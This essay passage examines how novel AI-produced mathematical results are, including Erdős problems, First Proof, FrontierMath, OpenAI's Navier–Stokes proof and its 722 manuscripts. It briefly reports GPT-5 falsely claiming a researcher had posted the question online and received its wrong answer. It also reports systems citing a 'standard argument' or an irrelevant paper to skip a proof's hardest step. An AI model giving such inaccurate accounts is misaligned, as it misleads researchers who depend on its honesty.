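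Nine of the remaining 13 solutions were already in the literature. Aletheia identified the earlier solution to five of these problems. It wrote its own solutions to the other four, and people later found earlier ones in print. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they and others found earlier work. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error. One reduction came after publication, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a review of AI and formal mathematics, still gives the older count of five new solutions and eight in print.

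Feng and colleagues say even their final count is an upper bound on novelty. Their experts thought none of the four new solutions would merit a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises for anyone who knew the literature.

They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model may reproduce something from its training data without identifying the source. Their most suspicious case is Problem 1089, which is to find how many points are needed in a space of many dimensions to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. For three distances in 100 dimensions, Aletheia's solution puts the answer between 5,051 and 5,152. Two mathematicians had settled the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realizing that Erdős had asked it. That paper never appears in Aletheia's log, but its sequel, which has an almost identical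 title and two of the same authors, appears repeatedly. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* credits Gemini with finding the 1981 remark, but Feng and colleagues write that their human experts found it.

### Tao's record and Problem 397

Tao started a public page that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Scientific American used this page to report in February 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October. Most of that help was literature search. In many other cases, models had pieced together existing theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model had proved something new with little human input.

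Most of the 100 were never claims of novelty, so these figures don't show how often such a claim is wrong. Feng and colleagues name four AI-assisted results, on Problems 281, 333, 397 and 1026, that people announced as new before someone found an earlier solution. By their count, models had by then produced new solutions, at least in part, to ten problems without human help. They count Problem 281 among the ten because the model's proof differs from the published one. Tao was less favourable in early 2026, when he wrote that people had later found published solutions to most of the problems AI had solved by then.

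Problem 397 shows how easily this can happen. It concerns the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, which is 6 for m = 2, 20 for m = 3 and 70 for m = 4. Erdős and Graham asked whether two products of such numbers can be equal in only finitely many ways if no value of m appears twice. Aletheia found a method that produces infinitely many such equalities. For example, the numbers for m = 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those for m = 2, 6 and 49.

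One can check this without calculating the two largest numbers. The numbers for 3 and 4 multiply to 1,400, and those for 2 and 6 multiply to 5,544, which gives a ratio of 25/99. The number for m is 2(2m − 1)/m times the number for m − 1. For m = 50 this factor is 198/50, or 99/25, which cancels the first ratio. For any k from 3 upwards, the general recipe uses k, 2k − 2 and 2(2k − 1)² on one side, and k − 1, 2k and 2(2k − 1)² − 1 on the other. Checking the recipe takes a few lines of algebra, so the difficulty is in finding it.

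After Aletheia's run in December, people using GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a formal prover from the company Harmonic, found the same counterexample. Then someone noticed that the question, which Bloom's site marked open in 2025, was essentially Problem 3 from the first day of a 2012 test that China used to select teenagers for its IMO team. One poster on a forum page about that test calls the problem "too easy".

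The answer to Problem 333 follows immediately from a theorem that Erdős had published with a co-author before he posed the problem. People on social media briefly celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro's solution as the first fully AI-generated solution to an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues corrected the claim because Aletheia had already found the answer in print.

### Neglected problems

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". They note that human mathematicians usually rediscover published results less often than this. Their explanation is that the AI solutions are so simple that they would attract little attention if they came from a person. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says that most Erdős problems are isolated questions whose solutions need not have wider implications. Solving an obscure one is rarely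 worth a journal article, so a solution can exist without anyone connecting it to the problem.

The high rate of matches is partly a selection effect. Aletheia gave useful answers to 13 of the 700 problems (less than 2%). These were presumably among the easiest, and easy problems are the ones somebody is most likely to have solved in passing, so we can't infer that most of the other 687 also have solutions in print. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly describes the solutions from early 2026 as "low-hanging fruit", including solutions to problems that really were open.

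The same caution applies to other lists of open problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests language models on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of whole-number sequences, and warns that most of them have probably received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. For 47%, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

The age of a problem is poor evidence of its difficulty unless people have worked on it. Failed attempts by experts and published partial results are better evidence. A problem with that history is also less likely to be solved by recombining standard methods, because experts will have tried many of the obvious combinations. A neglected problem may still be hard, but the label "open" is no reason to expect it to be.

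### The complaint about OpenAI's ten results

By August 2026, the argument had shifted from whole solutions to the ideas inside them. OpenAI published ten results that it said came from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says each result solves, or makes substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. The original announcement, which Willison (2026) quoted at the time, made the stronger claim that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Willison also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success.

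Within days, mathematicians complained that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit (Howlett, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). One of these results improves the best estimate of how densely equal balls can fill a space of a thousand or more dimensions. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that the paper presented this argument as OpenAI's own. He called the failure to credit earlier work deliberate and said it pointed to research misconduct.

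The other result is about groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. OpenAI's paper proves that at least one group isn't. The key step combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-authored. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, argued that these papers show humans were not stuck on the problem. But he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier ideas in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration.

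OpenAI responded by rewording its announcement, and the page no longer claims a decade without progress. It says that OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and "take responsibility for their correctness", while the system generated the arguments. It also says that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced. In context, this is an argument against claiming human authorship for an AI's proof. It doesn't address Miller's complaint, which is about credit to earlier papers. The Lean versions of the proofs don't address it either, since a proof can be correct without crediting anyone. OpenAI's September announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations led to another dispute over credit, as Kakaes reports in *Transformation*.

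Miller and Fournier-Facio objected to missing credit for ideas used in the proofs. Neither claimed that the final theorem had appeared before, whereas Bloom's point was that the answers were already in print. Thom himself called the result on groups "creative and at the same time elementary".

Howlett describes the model's strength as "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" and contrasts this with a profound intellectual leap. Patient assembly may still involve a lot of search if there were many possible pieces. Thom had co-authored both papers, so the two ideas were not from distant fields, and a specialist could easily have known both. But evidently no specialist had combined them in seven years. This makes the result much better evidence than the solution to Problem 397, though it still falls short of a new method.

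### Four explanations of a match

When an AI's solution matches earlier work, there are four possible explanations. The model may have looked the work up or been trained on it. It may have reached the solution by recombining the field's standard methods, or it may have independently found a step that those methods don't supply.

| Explanation | Search log | Training cutoff | Comparison of the proofs | Evidence for general search |
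|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked it up | Shows the source | Doesn't matter | Usually the same | Almost none |
| Had it in its training data | Shows no source | After the earlier work appeared | Often the same, even in arbitrary details | Almost none |
| Recombined known methods | Shows no source | Before the earlier work, in a clear case | Similar if there are few natural routes | About as much as a contest problem |
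| Found a new step independently | Shows no source | Before the earlier work, in a clear case | May differ, with a step that experts don't recognise | As much as a solution nobody had |

To test general search, a problem's solution only has to be new to the solver, which Boden calls P-creativity. If we knew that a model had neither read nor remembered a solution, rediscovering it would be as informative as solving an equally hard open problem. This is hard to establish for old results.

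Even if a model's log shows that it didn't look up a solution, the model may have remembered one from training. Aletheia's solution to Problem 659, for instance, is close to a 2014 blog post by the mathematician Adam Sheffer. Feng and colleagues searched the log and confirmed that Aletheia had not opened the post. But the post had been online for eleven years, so the model could easily have trained on it or on something derived from it.

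Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan discovered that similar proofs are also ambiguous. They had asked GPT-5 a question that can be put as a puzzle about n points. A "check" is a list of pairs of points, and it detects a group of points if the group contains an odd number of the listed pairs. The puzzle is to find the fewest checks that together detect every group of two or more points. For three points, one check listing all three pairs is enough, because any two points contain one pair and all three contain three. For four points, listing all the pairs fails because the whole group contains six.

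GPT-5 first gave several faulty arguments for a wrong answer. It also falsely claimed that one of the two researchers had asked the question on a website and received that answer. When Guruswami and Gopalan challenged it, it produced an elegant proof that at least n/2 (rounded down) checks are needed. They then found a construction showing that this many are enough. They were delighted, but then learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his.

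Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. This is the most likely explanation, but the proof relies on a classical theorem that another solver might have thought to use. On other attempts, GPT-5 set the problem up correctly but derived only a weaker bound. This could mean that it partly recalled the proof, or that it was working the proof out and sometimes failed. A match in arbitrary details, such as an unnecessary step or an odd choice of constants, would be stronger evidence of copying than a match in the main idea.

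Dates can rule out memory more convincingly. In Problem 935, the "powerful part" of a number is what remains after removing every prime that divides it only once. One question is whether the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2) can exceed n² by an arbitrarily large factor. Aletheia used solutions of the equation x² − 8y² = 1 to find consecutive numbers that equal their own powerful parts, such as 288 = 8 × 6² and 289 = 17². Their product is more than n². Aletheia then proved that n + 2 can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime.

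After Feng and colleagues published this as a new partial solution, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn pointed out that he had posted the same construction on Bloom's site on 20 November 2025, less than two weeks before Aletheia's run began. Aletheia is unlikely to have copied it, because Feng and colleagues checked the log and found that it hadn't opened that page, and van Doorn's comment came after the base model's training cutoff. But there is little sign of a new idea. Recombining known methods explains the match well, since using such equations to find neighbouring powerful numbers is standard, and Feng and colleagues rate the whole argument as a graduate exercise.

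The best documented attempt at an independent rediscovery was Bubeck's experiment in August 2025. A recent paper was about when each step of gradient descent improves the result by no more than the previous step did. Its first version proved that this holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope can change, and that it can fail above 1.75/L. A second version proved that it holds up to 1.75/L. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the paper's result. It produced a correct proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L in about 18 minutes.

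Bubeck says the paper was too recent to be in GPT-5's training data, and he confirmed from the reasoning traces that the model hadn't searched the web. Its proof was also quite different from the one in the second version, so copying is very unlikely. However, Bubeck describes GPT-5 Pro's proof as a more standard variant of the one in the first version, which he had supplied. The paper's proof of 1.75/L uses a clever weighting of several inequalities, and GPT-5 Pro didn't find that step or another way to reach 1.75/L. Bubeck adds that unreleased OpenAI models, given a few hours, derived 1.75/L without seeing the first version. That would be better evidence of a new step, but he doesn't report the same checks for those runs.

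Researchers can also try to avoid the problem by using unpublished results. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did this in a challenge called First Proof, with questions they had answered in their own unpublished work. They tested the questions on language models to check that the answers were not in the training data. Even so, one of them, Martin Hairer, had overlooked a partial proof on his own website, and it turned up in an internet archive within days.

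## Have models solved problems whose answers nobody had?

The mathematicians who wrote First Proof's ten questions already had the answers. For a model that can't have read those answers, the questions test as much as open problems do. They also have an advantage over open problems, because people know each one can be solved and roughly how long the solution took.

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) drew the questions in *First Proof* from nine fields, mostly from lemmas (intermediate results) in larger works, with proofs of about five pages or less. They posted the answers in encrypted form and revealed them on 13 February, about a week after posting the questions. In earlier single-attempt trials, the best public models had struggled with many of the questions.

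Anyone could enter First Proof, but nobody formally graded the entries or checked how much help a model had received. OpenAI said it ran its model with "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a post introducing a guest article by Tamara Kolda of the First Proof team, notes that the rules forbade this. Choosing which earlier approach to retry is a large part of search, so OpenAI's entries can't show how well the model would have searched alone.

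### A test with referees

The second batch was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves on their own cloud machines, with no human contact and a 24-hour limit. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses (programs that call public models many times) from university teams. About 30 specialists refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Nature described the second batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

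Contributors had to supply problems that needed a non-standard insight and write down in advance what was new about their own proof and how hard it had been to find. The organisers first tried the problems on other models and dropped two whose answers turned out to be close to something already published.

At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. For two more, the referees thought an approach might work after substantial repairs. No system made much progress on the remaining one, a problem in metric geometry. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, the best model got six or seven problems basically right. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, while the harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, cost $4,799.

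Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had recently proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, settling a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he replaced the smooth paper with triangles that shrink along one edge and stretch along the other two, so his theorem no longer applied directly. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his solution could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

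Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his proof to the triangles. One followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels on the diagrams, without citing it. Recognising which paper was relevant and reworking its argument is a real achievement, but the method was already in print. The organisers found that systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results.

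### A proof that missed the connection

The referees' reports on Problem 3 are more informative about search. Suppose several people hold shares that add up to 1, and each independently votes yes with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the yes voters' shares total at least p with probability at least p, however the shares are divided.

Some values of p are easy to rule out. With three equal shares and p = 0.4, the yes side needs at least two votes, which it gets with probability only 0.352. The same three shares rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equal shares rule out every p between 1/2 and 1. Values of 1/3 and below are the hard cases.

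Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, proved that the inequality holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. They considered this connection their main new idea. The conjecture concerns how many groups of a given size, drawn from a list of numbers with a non-negative total, must also have a non-negative total.

A harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University missed this connection. It proved the inequality when p is 1/k for a whole number k, a case similar to earlier work, and then used an argument about pairs to prove it for 2/k when k is at least 6. The result for 2/k, which covers values such as 2/7, appears to be new. All three referees judged the mathematics correct and novel, and asked for minor revisions.

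The central criterion in the system's proof was a case of the conjecture that the system had failed to recognise. If it had made the connection, it could have looked up the theorem that Milojević and Sudakov used. The system therefore reached a useful idea by working on the problem but failed at recall. One would expect the opposite from a system that mostly retrieves stored solutions. However, the new step was modest, and the conjecture was a more distant connection than any the system found.

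Problem 5 concerns an equation for heat flow with random noise and an abrupt push whenever the temperature passes through zero. Its contributors had already proved that the equation has at most one long-run equilibrium. The proof took them four to five weeks and required specialists in different techniques. One AI system proved the same result correctly by a different route, which impressed the referees.

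The weaker solutions worked through routine steps in detail, then skipped the hardest step by calling it a "standard argument" or citing a paper that didn't contain it. One would expect this from a model that can imitate the form of a finished proof but can't find the step the proof depends on. The organisers planned a third batch for August to October 2026.

### Problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve

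In January 2026, Epoch AI released the pilot version of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of 14 problems that professional mathematicians had seriously attempted without success. Contributors estimated that between two and 100 people had tried each problem, and that the person best placed to solve it would need between a week and ten years of full-time work to have a 50% chance of solving it. They warned that these time estimates might be little better than noise.

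A program must be able to check each answer. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose roots have the symmetry group M₂₃. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists, and checking a candidate is quick, but no known method can find one, even with a very large computer search.

Epoch also listed in advance what would make a success less impressive. People might have supplied the main idea, an overlooked paper might have contained most of the solution, a supercomputer might have found the answer by brute force, or the checking program might have accepted an answer that didn't solve the intended problem. Adapting known results in a new way would not count against a success, because much of mathematical research consists of this.

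At launch, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions of the problems that had known answers, but showed little promise on the unsolved problems themselves. Sometimes they kept trying numerical optimisation when the problem probably needed an idea, and sometimes they recognised the problem as open and stopped. Epoch removes each problem once somebody solves it, so the benchmark produces a list of solved problems rather than a percentage score for comparing models.

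FrontierMath Erdős, which followed in September, has 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two on the fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. The same model had solved all but one of the non-public problems in FrontierMath's corrected Tier 4. Both benchmarks contain very hard mathematics, but someone had already solved every problem in Tier 4.

Astra's low score doesn't prove that it can solve only the kinds of problems people have already solved, because the score partly reflects how the problems were selected. By September, mathematicians and AI systems had spent nearly a year clearing easy problems from Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems. The remaining problems were still unsolved after all these attempts.

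### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down by reaching unlimited speed in finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that an internal model had found a flow that breaks down.

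The official problem has four versions. A and B state that a flow without any outside force always stays smooth, while C and D state that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. This would resolve the prize problem as the institute wrote it, but it wouldn't settle whether a flow without an outside force can break down.

Including a force makes the problem easier to approach, because one can choose a flow that breaks down, put it into the equations, and define the force as whatever makes them balance. Usually this force also becomes infinite, which the problem does not allow. The flow must therefore make the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity all grow without limit but cancel almost exactly, leaving a smooth force. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches long and thin as it speeds up.

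The search for the Navier–Stokes proof produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly the length of a million novels. About 10,000 copies of the model worked at once in the group that found the proof, and the agents reached a solution 88 hours after the first of them started.

People also directed this search. OpenAI's staff assigned some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. About 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in the case with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The proof is therefore evidence about a system of models, software and people, and the published account doesn't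 include what each contributed to the decisive idea.

Mathematicians were close to a solution too. Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned little from its 166 pages. James Maynard of Oxford found it very hard to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Mathematicians can't say which steps of the proof are new until they can explain it.

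### What Lean checked

OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, which GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the Lean version gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But even if someone confirms that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about, the code may not follow the argument in the paper.

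Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, used a school-level example to show that translating a proof into Lean can hide an error in the original. They gave Astra an incorrect proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but it equals (x + 1)(x − 1)². When they asked Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

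They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain solution using m + 4 derivatives of the starting function. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5. The paper sums terms that shrink like 1/|k|³ over the points k of a two-dimensional grid. This sum is finite because the number of grid points at distance r grows only like r, so their combined contribution shrinks like 1/r². The Lean code uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires an extra derivative.

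A missing derivative is a small difference, but elsewhere they found that the code proves a different bound on the fluid's pressure by a substantially different argument. They claim only that the Lean code does not guarantee that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

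If so, anyone looking for the model's new idea has to decide which proof to read. The proof in the paper is easier to follow, but Lean has checked only the formal proof.

Formal checking has improved quickly, though. In May 2026, Meta published translations of 26 textbooks, but the translations were full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code, and experts agreed that it worked. By November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours. Kakaes also reports that Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. Along the way, Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers.

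As translating proofs into Lean takes less work, confirming that they are correct will become much easier, but Lean doesn't check whether their ideas are new. A reliable translator would also let a model check its own arguments while it is still searching, so research mathematics would have something like the hidden tests in a programming contest.

### Did the model use unpublished work?

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been studying the Euler equations. According to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, they had found a case where the equations break down under an outside force, a step towards solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Rumours of their work spread before they published it.

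Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard the rumours and then completed the work with a single prompt. In his statement, quoted by Scientific American, he said OpenAI had entered the prompt only a few days earlier, when it had already heard about their work. He also suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work.

OpenAI agrees that it started on 1 September because of a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, and says it accessed no specific user data. It acknowledges that they were first on the forced version of the Euler problem, and says its own result is for the version without a force. It says it cannot rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

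OpenAI says it believed a rumour that somebody had solved the problem, which made the problem worth spending millions of dollars of computing power on. Researchers normally lack that advantage. The agents still had to find a proof, and OpenAI had some of them look in the wrong direction too, so the rumour can't have supplied much of the mathematics.

A leak through the training data would matter more, because the model might have learned part of the approach without leaving a trace in its logs. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without access to the model and its data. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. The evidence on search is harder to interpret because even a problem with no published solution may have a partial solution in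 somebody's chat history.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so most are not single objects that a program could have found by trial and error.

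International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release did not endorse the findings. About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the theorems in the code matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Such repairs are normal in research mathematics, and the three withdrawals in one day mostly show how little time anyone had to read the papers.

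OpenAI says that nearly all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, with an average of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. If that's true, the agent had to be good at choosing which ideas to try in its search, whereas a swarm of 10,000 agents can find a proof by trying a vast number of ideas.

### The zeta function: known tools and a new step

The most famous result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. Its zeros, the points where it equals 0, determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. All the zeros that matter for this lie in the vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that they all lie on the strip's center line, where the real part is 1/2.

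Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a sliver near the edge of the strip, and that sliver gets narrower higher up. The model's 199-page paper claims that there are none to the right of 7/8. If so, by symmetry there are none to the left of 1/8, and a quarter of the strip is empty. The error in the estimate for the number of primes below x would then be at most roughly x^(7/8). For example, there are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the error would be at most about 10³⁵. The Riemann hypothesis would lower this bound to around 10²⁰.

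This result has a Lean proof, which someone outside OpenAI has replicated. The theorem's statement in the code is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the zeta function, so the code is unlikely to prove the wrong theorem.

Most of the proof's tools were already known. The paper's new step is a sieve that lets two existing methods of comparison work together, which they previously could not. A sieve is a way of counting primes, or numbers like them, by removing multiples of smaller numbers and keeping track of the error. In their entry on the paper's originality, Leech and colleagues quote a commenter's verdict of "nothing much", with a question mark.

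The theorem astonished number theorists. Frank Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in a Hindustan Times article that a human who proved it would get "an instant Fields Medal".

These judgements are compatible, because one is about the methods and the others are about the theorem. A new sieve built to connect two known methods is close to what Boden calls combinational creativity. It is also far better evidence than a combination in a contest problem, since number theorists have worked on these questions for well over a century and evidently never found it. Calegari's comment suggests that many of them weren't looking, because they assumed any such result would come with a proof of the full hypothesis. That assumption would have discouraged them from a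 search that a machine could carry out.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, however, the zeta result was an exception to the standard procedure, and people edited its write-up to make it easier to read. The three-hour average is therefore not evidence of how much searching this proof took.

Another manuscript may show a larger change of approach. It concerns equations made from whole numbers and unknowns using addition and multiplication, such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can always decide whether such an equation has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's proof doesn't use such a formula. This looks a little like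 Kekulé giving up his strings of carbon atoms, but the proof depends on two other results from the same release that nobody has confirmed.

Experts have not described the methods used in most of the manuscripts. According to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), mathematicians will probably need months to determine whether the proofs contain important new ideas or mostly combine existing techniques. Xie's early survey graded some ideas as new and others as combinations, so the manuscripts may include both.

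### The claims of 26 October

OpenAI announced three more results before mathematicians had worked through the first 372. One of the three is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a question about how little space one needs to turn a thin needle around. Until this autumn, mathematicians had proved the conjecture only for three dimensions or fewer. OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof for four dimensions, and the new proof covers any number of dimensions.

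The company also claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that, for a standard kind of logical puzzle, the worst-case time any program needs grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. A disproof would mean a much faster method exists, though not necessarily a practical one. It would also refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that is the basis for expecting many FormulaOne problems to be hard. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI released the model's output on both results so that experts could begin to work out what they mean.

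OpenAI withheld the third proof, which is 1,147 pages long and concerns another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory. The theory is part of the mathematics physicists use to describe elementary particles. It makes accurate predictions, but nobody had shown that it rests on sound mathematics. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists. The prize problem also asks for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle cannot have an arbitrarily small mass.

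A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof, and its members have said they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. In a dispatch dated 11 November, Kakaes described them as still vetting it. Until others can read the proof, it adds nothing to the evidence on novelty. The other two results could add a lot, but experts must first confirm them and explain how they work.

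### What 372 out of 4,000 can show

The 372 published results are about 9% of the problems OpenAI posed. This percentage is more informative than a list of successes, and it is remarkable if the problems were as hard as OpenAI suggests. But very different kinds of search could produce it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a solver manages 90% of the problems that known techniques can reach. If it only recombines those techniques, it solves none of the others, and it scores 9% overall when 10% of the problems are within reach. If it searches more generally and solves 5% of the others, it also scores about 9% when only 5% are within reach.

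| Invented case | Within reach of known techniques | Solved | Beyond known techniques | Solved | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination only | 400 | 360 | 3,600 | 0 | 360 |
| General search | 200 | 180 | 3,800 | 190 | 370 |

The two totals are almost the same, and nobody knows in advance how many of the 4,000 problems known techniques could solve, so the totals can't distinguish the two cases. Reading the solutions would, since about half of those in the second row would contain something that experts don't recognise. It would also be evidence for recombination if the model solved nearly every problem with a close relative in the literature and almost nothing else. Mathematicians can't check this, because OpenAI has published the number of problems but not the model's attempts at the ones it failed to solve.

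Even the 9% could be too low or too high. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the model may have solved more problems. But only 63% of the published results are supposed to be full solutions, or about 6% of the 4,000, and some of these may be wrong. The rate also depends heavily on which problems one chooses. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a success rate of 45%.

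The missing prompts are a problem because a prompt can narrow the search by suggesting a method, mentioning a useful paper, or revealing whether the statement is true. The prompts for the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem included the Euler solution. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the October results, along with shortened summaries of the model's reasoning. Some early press reports said that OpenAI had released no prompts.

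Even if each result came from "a single agent from a single prompt", OpenAI may have run that prompt many times. Enough independent runs can turn a small chance of success into a large one, as with AlphaCode's programs. The three-hour average seems to cover only the selected results, so it excludes the computing spent on failures. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the total would be about 32 hours per published result. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, thinks people should treat the single-agent claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results.

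The essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) presents the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks for the expense, the amount of human supervision, the tasks, the success rate and the quality. First Proof provided nearly all of these details for ten problems. OpenAI's release covers far more mathematics, but several of the details are either missing or supported only by the company's own statements.

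Researchers can avoid some of these flaws by choosing questions at random. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample from OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures by human mathematicians, so that failures count as much as successes. A similar test of OpenAI's unreleased model, with published prompts and a fixed number of attempts, would show much more clearly which kinds of problems it can't solve. OpenAI says it is working on a responsible release but has given no date.

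## Would a new theorem test the 2021 claim at all?

Testing a model on a random sample of conjectures, and publishing every attempt, would show how well it searches in mathematics but might still show little about search in general. Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that a shallow prover might prove even the ABC Conjecture, so his supporters can respond to the proofs of 2026 by saying that his claim never depended on mathematics. His critics can answer that he also described mathematics as full of goals, and that it's too late to exclude the subject now that machines are good at it.

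### What science adds

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the difference between proving theorems and doing science on 5 September. Ngo was mainly interested in AI systems that solve scientific problems, but had started with theorem-proving because it seemed a clearer case. When Yudkowsky asked why science would be much harder, Ngo guessed that people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor, and added that science also requires forming hypotheses about the real world and designing experiments to distinguish between them.

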